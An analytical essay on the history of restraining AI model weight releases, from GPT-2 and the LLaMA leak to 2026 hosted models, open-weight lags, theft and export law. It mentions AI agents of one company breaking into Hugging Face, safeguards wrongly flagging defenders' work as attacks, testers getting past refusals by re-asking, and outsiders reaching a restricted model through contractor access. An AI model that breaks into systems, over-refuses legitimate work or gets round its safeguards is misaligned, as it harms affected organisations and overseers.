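Shevlane estimates the effective delay at four to seven months, depending on what counts as being able to get the model. The upper end fits CTRL, and the lower end fits the Grover paper, whose lead author emailed the largest generator to researchers with little checking. The Grover team had also published the large detector, an adapted copy of the generator. Shevlane raises the possibility that an attacker could have recovered the generator from the detector, though nobody is known to have tried.

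OpenGPT-2 appeared a little over six months after the announcement, which is within that range. By the stricter standard, a determined impostor could have had a comparable model three months before the students published, so their release gave earlier access only to people unwilling to lie in an email to get one.

### LLaMA: two months to six

The leak came so early that nearly all of Meta's intended restriction was still to run. Several developers soon offered models that people could download legally and use for business:

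- MosaicML, a Californian company that sold software for training models, published MPT-7B on 5 May 2023. It reported scores close to those of the smallest LLaMA and a training cost of about 200,000 dollars.
- The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, announced Falcon-40B on 25 May and dropped its demand for royalties a few days later.
- Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, of the University of California, Berkeley, rebuilt the smaller LLaMA models from public data under the name OpenLLaMA. They posted a half-trained version in early May and the finished 7-billion-parameter model on 7 June.

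None of these clearly matched the largest LLaMA. Falcon-40B overtook it on Hugging Face's public ranking, but the ranking used a scoring method that understated LLaMA's result on the MMLU exam. The next downloadable model clearly as good as LLaMA was Meta's own Llama 2.

| Solo act | Next comparable weights | Published | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-2, 22 August 2019 | Salesforce's CTRL | 11 September 2019 | 20 |
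| | OpenAI's largest GPT-2 | 5 November 2019 | 75 |
| LLaMA leak, 3 March 2023 | MPT-7B (smallest LLaMA only) | 5 May 2023 | 63 |
| | Falcon-40B (close to the largest) | 25 May 2023 | 83 |
| | OpenLLaMA 7B, finished (smallest only) | 7 June 2023 | 96 |
| | Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 137 |

Llama 2 presents the same problem as OpenAI's November release, since Meta might have restricted it too if the first LLaMA had not leaked. According to Meta's documentation, Llama 2's training began in January 2023, before Meta announced the first LLaMA. The leak therefore can't have caused Meta to build Llama 2, though it may have led Meta to release it on easier terms.

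The Falcon models are useful evidence here because the institute that developed them relied little on Meta's work. It says it began training Falcon-40B in December 2022, three months before the leak. On 6 September 2023 it published Falcon-180B, which scored above the largest LLaMA. So even if Meta had kept everything restricted, people would probably have had weights of that quality about 187 days after the leak. OpenLLaMA is less independent because its makers copied Meta's recipe, but they could have done that from the published paper.

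Somebody else might also have leaked LLaMA, since Meta kept sending out the weights. Nobody knows how soon that would have happened. If leaks happen at random at a steady rate, a first leak after seven days is compatible with an average wait of anywhere from two days to nine months.

Judging only by other developers' releases, Meta's restriction would have lasted 70 to 144 days for most purposes without the leak. The leak removed 63 to 137 of those days, or at least nine-tenths of the restriction. The Brown students removed about a tenth of GPT-2's delay if CTRL was coming anyway, and a little over a quarter if it wasn't. The futility argument is therefore much stronger for GPT-2 than for LLaMA, although Meta had made few plans to use the lost time.

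### More parties, shorter gaps

A simple calculation shows why gaps like these tend to be short. If N groups will each publish an equivalent model within the next twelve months, with every date equally likely, the first will publish after an average of 12/(N + 1) months, and the second will follow after the same average interval. Both intervals average two months with five groups, one month with eleven, and about a week with fifty.

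When many groups can act, one group's restraint delays release only a little, and the restraint of all of them together doesn't last long either. Real release dates are less random than this assumes, because groups copy, race and wait for each other. But the most important number is still N, the number of groups able to act, which for GPT-2 depended heavily on the cost of training.

### What a GPT-2 costs now

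Willison reproduces Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI's training run cost 43,000 dollars. The estimate assumes 32 of Google's chips running for 168 hours at eight dollars an hour each.

People often quote a much lower figure, 20 dollars, from instructions that Karpathy published in May 2024. That is the cost of reproducing the smallest GPT-2, as Willison (2024) explains in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. OpenAI never withheld that version, so its cost has no bearing on the delay.

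Karpathy trained the full-size model that July in 24 hours, on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $672. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* mostly credits newer hardware. The summary of his post in Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) also credits better software and data, and repeats his warning that he had not tested the result thoroughly.

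The lowest figures come from Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a public project for training small chatbots. By March 2026 its standard run took about two hours and cost $48, or around $15 on spare cloud capacity that the provider can reclaim at any time. RepoPilot, a site that generates summaries of software projects, lists a 1.65-hour run from 14 March, which would cost about $40 at the regular rate.

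| Date | What the money bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's largest GPT-2 | about $43,000 |
| August 2019 | OpenGPT-2, one training run | about $50,000 |
| May 2024 | The smallest GPT-2 | $20 |
| July 2024 | A rebuild at the full size | $672 |
| January 2026 | A different model with a slightly better score | $73 |
| March 2026 | The same, trained on better data | $48 |

The 2026 models differ from GPT-2, and Karpathy checks only that they beat the largest GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. The project ranks the fastest runs that do, which encourages people to tune their models for that score. One of the biggest recent speedups, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from switching to a dataset that Nvidia had prepared, and nobody had such a dataset in 2019. The latest price for a model of the original size is therefore still $672, while matching GPT-2's performance on those tests costs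 about $48.

Karpathy calculates that the cost of training GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a run that cost 43,000 dollars in February 2019 would still have cost about 25,000 that September, so falling prices did little to end OpenAI's delay. Google's free machines and the Grover team's code contributed much more. Over several years, though, falling prices would have ended any restraint.

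Larger models take longer to become affordable for students. Training the largest LLaMA would have cost an outsider around two million dollars in 2023. At the same rate of decline, that cost would take about four years to fall to 50,000 dollars, the value of the Brown students' run. The rate may not apply, since hobbyists have put unusual effort into GPT-2, and one small model is thin evidence about big ones. MosaicML and the institute in Abu Dhabi didn't have to wait, because they could pay 2023 prices.

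### How far behind are open weights?

Today the leading American companies offer most of their best models only through hosted access. The useful measure is how long it takes someone to publish the weights of an equally capable model, either independently or with help from the hosted models' output.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at around three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

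The lag has been much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a test of how well models write unusual machine-learning programs, found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first to do so was Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. The first really capable open-weight model of this kind came only four months later, though it did not fully catch up.

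Computer hacking has received the closest attention because its potential for harm is easier to see. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, with five attempts at each. It also tested them in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier models from Anthropic. GLM-5.2 did about as well as an Anthropic model from February on the short tasks and one from the previous November on the simulated network, a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

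AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests and the networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. It also thought its methods slightly underestimated the open-weight models. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, reached a similar result in July. It rated GLM-5.2 about level overall with a hosted model from December 2025, and about level on hacking with the February one.

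In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a slightly longer lag in hacking ability, six to seven months, using the successor model GLM-5.3. Its tests differ from AISI's, so the lag may not have grown. But AISI had warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight developers would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two hosted models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, and a lag of six or seven months puts it level with hosted models from January or February, so on Epoch's tests open weights had apparently not matched those jumps by August.

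All of these lags depend on the tests used to measure them. Developers can train a model to score highly on well-known public tests, and open-weight models have tended to look further behind on private ones.

AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can fix weaknesses before anyone can run an equally capable model without supervision. OpenAI wanted something similar from its staged release, but the lag doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. In late October, Epoch gave an example of what defenders have to prepare for. Its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about 1,000 dollars each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

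The lag also suggests that if someone leaked the weights of a leading hosted model on the day it launched, the public would get weights that capable about four to seven months early, compared with two to four and a half months for LLaMA.

### Who could end a restraint today

Anyone with 50 dollars and some patience can now train a model like GPT-2, so no agreement among laboratories could keep that ability private, even if every existing copy disappeared.

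Few companies could publish the weights of a model only a few months behind the best. Epoch's comparison includes recent open-weight models from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and from OpenAI and Google in the United States. It also includes models from Anthropic, Meta and xAI that are strong enough to matter if those companies published the weights. That makes six to nine parties, much like the eight groups of 2019. If publishing is moderately harmful and each party judges independently, as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one would wrongly publish is 65% with six parties and 79% with nine.

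The kind of party involved has changed more than the number of parties. Companies have replaced students using machines borrowed from Google. Companies are easier to find and talk to, and governments can regulate them. But several of these companies publish weights as part of their business and would need a reason to stop, whereas the students in 2019 needed a reason to publish at all.

A single company's release still shortens the public's wait only slightly. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5 fifteen days later. They scored 148.2 and 146.6 on Epoch's index, a difference well within the index's margin of error. If an 8-point gap corresponds to four months, 1.6 points is about three and a half weeks. If Moonshot had withheld K2.5, the public would have had a model nearly as good within weeks, much as CTRL followed OpenGPT-2.

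Restraint by one of these companies works the same way. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). This delayed public access to a model of that ability only for as long as no rival had one ready to publish.

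## What has kept later models in, and what has not

Fewer than ten companies could now release the weights of a model close to the best, and most of them keep their strongest models private, though they have no agreement to do so. They rely on publication norms, internal review, hosted access, vetting of recipients, computer security and the law. Each of these has failed at least once since 2019, but some have lasted much longer than the restraint over GPT-2 did.

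### GPT-3 and hosted access

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Outside estimates put the cost of one training run at several million dollars. OpenAI published a paper but not the weights, and two weeks later it began letting approved applicants use the model through an API.

OpenAI gave three reasons for keeping GPT-3 private. Selling access would pay for research, few outsiders had the machines to run such a large model, and the company could respond to misuse more easily. Only the last reason concerns safety, and having the other two probably helped the policy last. OpenAI had lost goodwill by withholding GPT-2 and made no money from it, whereas keeping GPT-3 private let it sell access.

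Hosting GPT-3 also let OpenAI control how people used it, which it could never do with GPT-2. In 2021 OpenAI found through monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI told the game's makers to act, and they installed a filter. Players complained that it blocked harmless stories and that staff could read private ones. Some players started a rival service, NovelAI, using models that anyone could download.

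Those models came from EleutherAI, a group that Connor Leahy founded on a chat server in July 2020 with two other programmers, Sid Black and Leo Gao. A year earlier, Leahy had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. The founders wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Google's research programme again lent the chips for the first models, and the group published its training data and code as well as its weights.

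| Model | Published | Parameters | Months after GPT-3 | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 10 | Anyone |
| EleutherAI's GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 12 | Anyone |
| EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 20 | Anyone |
| Meta's OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | 23 | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 25 | Anyone |
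| Meta's LLaMA, leaked | March 2023 | Up to 65 billion | 33 | Anyone, after the leak |

EleutherAI's largest model had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. BLOOM had slightly more parameters than GPT-3 but generally scored lower on English tests, even though more than a thousand researchers worked on it and the French state lent them a supercomputer. The first model that clearly matched GPT-3 and that anybody could download was probably LLaMA, which leaked almost three years after GPT-3 came out. The public had waited about six months for an equivalent of GPT-2.

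Most of the difference came from cost, but several companies that could afford to train large models also kept their weights private. AI21, which had followed OpenAI's lead in 2019, sold hosted access to a model of GPT-3's size from August 2021, and DeepMind described an even larger one, Gopher, that December without releasing it. Solaiman found that limiting access had become more common since GPT-2's staged release, and that developers mostly published models under six billion parameters and kept more powerful ones closed. This could last without the companies trusting each other, because each had its own reasons to keep its weights private.

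In 2019 Buck Shlegeris had persuaded Leahy to respect a laboratory's wish for time to study its model. That reason did not apply to GPT-3, because OpenAI was selling access and had given no date for releasing the weights, so Leahy's change of course is smaller than it looks. He argued in June 2021 that safety researchers needed large models they could take apart, and that well-funded organisations could already train their own. The Brown students had said much the same about GPT-2. The developer of WormGPT later used GPT-J for his criminal chatbot. Leahy went on to co-found an AI safety company, Conjecture, and has since campaigned for governments to stop companies from building superintelligent AI.

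Nobody is known to have leaked GPT-3's weights, but outsiders did learn some things through the API. Solaiman mentions that they used EleutherAI's testing software to work out the undisclosed sizes of the versions OpenAI was selling. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two of the smallest models in the GPT-3 family for less than 20 dollars, and OpenAI then changed its API to make this harder. One layer is a small part of a model, and they had no way to get the rest.

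### Weights that went to chosen recipients

Developers who distributed model weights kept losing control of them. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in August 2022, 12 days after hosted access began, when Stability AI was already letting researchers apply for them. The company published the weights itself on 22 August, so the leak made them public only slightly early. It still showed that offering a model through a hosted service does not keep its weights private if the developer also gives out copies.

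In January 2024 an anonymous user put a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people testing it noticed that it closely resembled a hosted model from Mistral, a French AI company. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built by training Llama 2 further. The customer's copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can identify a model's origin.

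A watermark can help a company identify whose copy leaked, but it only deters people who expect a penalty. Mistral does not appear to have announced one, and Mensch responded by jokingly asking for credit on the page where the files were posted. Mistral's reputation rested partly on free models, so it had little to gain from pursuing a fan over the leak.

Some recipient lists have not leaked. OpenAI's four partners kept GPT-2 private for months, and more than 30 teams did the same with the largest version of Grover. In both cases the recipients were researchers with their own projects, and the models were less famous than LLaMA. Few people wanted a copy badly enough to ask a recipient for one.

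In October 2022 intruders got into the code storage of NovelAI, the service that AI Dungeon players had moved to, and took its private image generator, which soon spread by torrent. The company had not sent the weights to any customer. Hosted access removes the risk that a recipient will leak the weights, but the developer still has to protect them from theft.

### Norms and review inside companies

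OpenAI hoped its staged release of GPT-2 would make it normal for labs to take time before releasing a model. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at NVIDIA, said in 2019 that the staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to copy but might set a precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that the industry instead chose to test a model, train it to refuse dangerous requests, document the results and then release it.

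Refusals protect a downloadable model much less than a hosted one. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks in 2026, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times, without needing to alter the weights.

Concern for reputation has restrained releases unevenly. It held Meta back for a time after scientists ridiculed Galactica, but Meta then learned from the LLaMA leak that it could withstand criticism and still benefit from openness. University researchers whose colleagues expect them to publish feel pressure to release. Solaiman cites a survey in which only about half of language researchers thought professionals should be responsible for misuse of the systems they release.

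A company's internal review can stop a release even when the rest of the field wants it. But managers can change their minds, as Meta's have. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open models the path forward, but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which ones it published. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the successor to its Llama models, without releasing the weights.

Four months later, on 10 August, Meta reversed course and released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, along with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to publish a version of Muse Spark within weeks. Zuckerberg complained that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories. Meta's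 policy followed its view of the competition as well as any assessment of the risks by its reviewers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic (2026) described the model as its most capable, with a "striking leap" in test scores over the previous one. The company's main worry was hacking. In one test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

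Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* describes Mythos as the first system since GPT-2 that a major developer had judged too dangerous for the public. That slightly overstates the case, since Google held back a chatbot in 2020 partly over safety, though no developer had been as public about such a decision in the years between.

Anthropic gave hosted access to the model to eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were meant to use it to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI had also wanted its delay to help defenders, but it never gave GPT-2 to the websites that would have had to filter the spam.

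Commentators compared Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-2. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, in an AI newsletter, observed that OpenAI had also warned about a model while withholding it in its early years, though it allowed that the caution might be justified. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Simon Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous is a great way to create excitement about it, but thought the caution was probably warranted this time. The Decoder also saw this case as different, because Anthropic could point to real flaws that nobody had noticed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

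Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private chat group had been getting around the restriction since the day the model was announced. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group used that person's access, along with details of Anthropic's past practices taken in an earlier breach of a training-data company, to guess where the model was. They reportedly did not use it for attacks, but still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating.

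David Lindner, a security executive, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Meta had the same weakest-link problem in 2023, when LLaMA's weights leaked. In this case, the outsiders could use Mythos Preview, but nobody has reported that they got its weights, so Anthropic could presumably still shut them out. Lindner also concluded, without offering evidence, that China must already have broken in.

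Competitors shortened the delay more than intruders did. The Decoder had suggested that OpenAI's next release would show whether Anthropic had set a norm. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 to the public that same month, though it kept the weights private. Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's model on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe had followed its release.

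According to the Russian technology site iXBT, Dario Amodei later said that Anthropic had planned a wide release for February but delayed it four months to strengthen its safeguards (*Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*, 2026). In June the company released two versions of the model. *Behold Mythos!* describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with unusually strict limits on what users could do, and Claude Mythos 5 as the version able to break into software previously thought secure. Only selected organisations got Mythos 5.

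### Would it have mattered if the weights had escaped?

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models were improving fast enough to make any restriction irrelevant. He was probably early, since the best open-weight model that month still trailed Mythos Preview on AISI's tests.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, wrote in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. His evidence was that Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos, and more than a month had passed without a disaster. The comparison is doubtful, because GLM-5.3 apparently did worse than Mythos on Epoch AI's tests.

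Then came a run of serious software flaws that people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" had been the wrong word. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is one of several steps in an attack. An attacker with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website.

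Nobody has shown how many of the flaws discovered in October were found with open-weight models, with hosted models or by people. Defenders were also using AI to look for flaws, so a surge in reports can mean that repairs are working. Clearer evidence of misuse comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

### Imitation and theft

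A competitor can also copy some of a hosted model's ability by *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. The Stanford group that built Alpaca from LLaMA did this on a small scale in 2023. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and one company's suggestion is weak evidence.

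American laboratories have a commercial reason to blame distillation for their rivals' progress, but Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that it could not explain away the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Lawfare. Amodei said he did not see distillation as a serious commercial threat, but he worried that a copy might acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

Theft of the weights themselves would be worse. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights. A company at level 3 should be able to withstand criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to withstand attacks by states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on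 two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm the report.

Larger models take longer to steal if a company limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold their weights. At one megabyte a second, copying the largest GPT-2 would take 50 minutes, the largest LLaMA a day and a half, and a one-terabyte model nearly 12 days. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025. They give its staff time to notice a theft in progress, but help little if nobody is monitoring transfers.

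Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that weights would be stolen anyway, so America might as well publish them. A theft by an intelligence service would be bad, but the model would not necessarily end up on 4chan. A government that has worked to gain an advantage has reason to keep it to itself, so even a stolen model might stay out of the hands of most criminals.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not ban publishing weights, but since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of smaller open models have fewer documentation requirements.

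A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token of training text. For the largest LLaMA, this gives 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly one-eighteenth of the threshold. The security duty would therefore probably not have applied to the weights that leaked in 2023.

A voluntary code that accompanies the Act lets companies stop protecting a model's weights once they have published them. It also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. These rules are sensible, since nobody needs to steal a model when one at least as good is free, but they mean that one developer's release can end another's duty to protect its weights.

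The United States has no general federal law on weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan that covers how they secure unreleased weights. It sets no minimum standard for that security, and a developer may still release the weights on purpose.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

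On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. Mayer Brown calls the order unprecedented. The department had long held that using software on someone else's computer was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power to control such use.

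The government feared that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that GPT-5.5 could do the same. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, the German broadcaster DW reports. OpenAI described this as a short-term step.

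*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. This is a far stronger check than anything OpenAI faced in 2019, but it works because these companies host their models. An official can order Anthropic to turn off Mythos 5 in an afternoon, but cannot do the same to a copy of GLM-5.3 on a stranger's computer. American export rules also generally don't cover information that its owner has made freely available to everyone.

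China may go further. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and restricting the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent and Moonshot then released models with reduced hacking ability, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship model without releasing the weights. The companies might also have had commercial reasons, but they were among the main publishers of open weights, and they held back soon after the proposal.

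### Whose agreement each safeguard needs

The safeguards differ in how many people can undo them.

| Safeguard | Who has to cooperate | Record | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication norms | Everyone able to publish an equivalent | Delayed GPT-2 by months | Outsiders wait for the most cautious lab |
| Company review | The company's own leaders | Meta reversed its policy twice | Outsiders can't check the reasons |
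| Hosted access | The developer | No known leak of GPT-3's weights | Researchers can't examine or alter the model |
| Named recipients | Every recipient | Held for GPT-2's partners, failed for LLaMA and Mistral | The developer chooses who does research |
| Secure storage | Staff and suppliers | Failed at NovelAI | Fewer people can work with the weights |
| Law | A government able to enforce it | Shut off two hosted models in June 2026 | Officials gain power over who uses AI |

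Hosted access and good security can protect a company's own weights even if everyone else disapproves, but they cannot keep an ability from the public if a rival publishes an equally good model. An ability stays private only if every developer able to publish it has a reason to hold back, whether profit, fear of blame or a legal order. Only law can give a reason to a developer that has none, and no single government's law covers every developer.

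Researchers lose the most when a model is available only through hosted access. Those who used GPT-2 to find where a model stores a fact needed its weights, and AISI says some of its own safety research needs weights too. Safeguards can also block defenders. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on Anthropic's models wrongly flagged its work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter that month urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need them.

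A developer could reduce this drawback by giving vetted researchers deeper access on its own computers, letting them inspect a model's internal workings without taking a copy. But the developer would still choose the researchers. Solaiman warns that large companies already shape the direction of AI research, and that the people most affected by their systems rarely work for them. Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos Preview is a mild example of the problem. Anthropic had good reason to start with the companies whose software most people use, and it gave four million dollars to open-source security groups. But several of the partners were among the richest companies in the world, and they got the best available tool for finding software flaws months before their smaller competitors.
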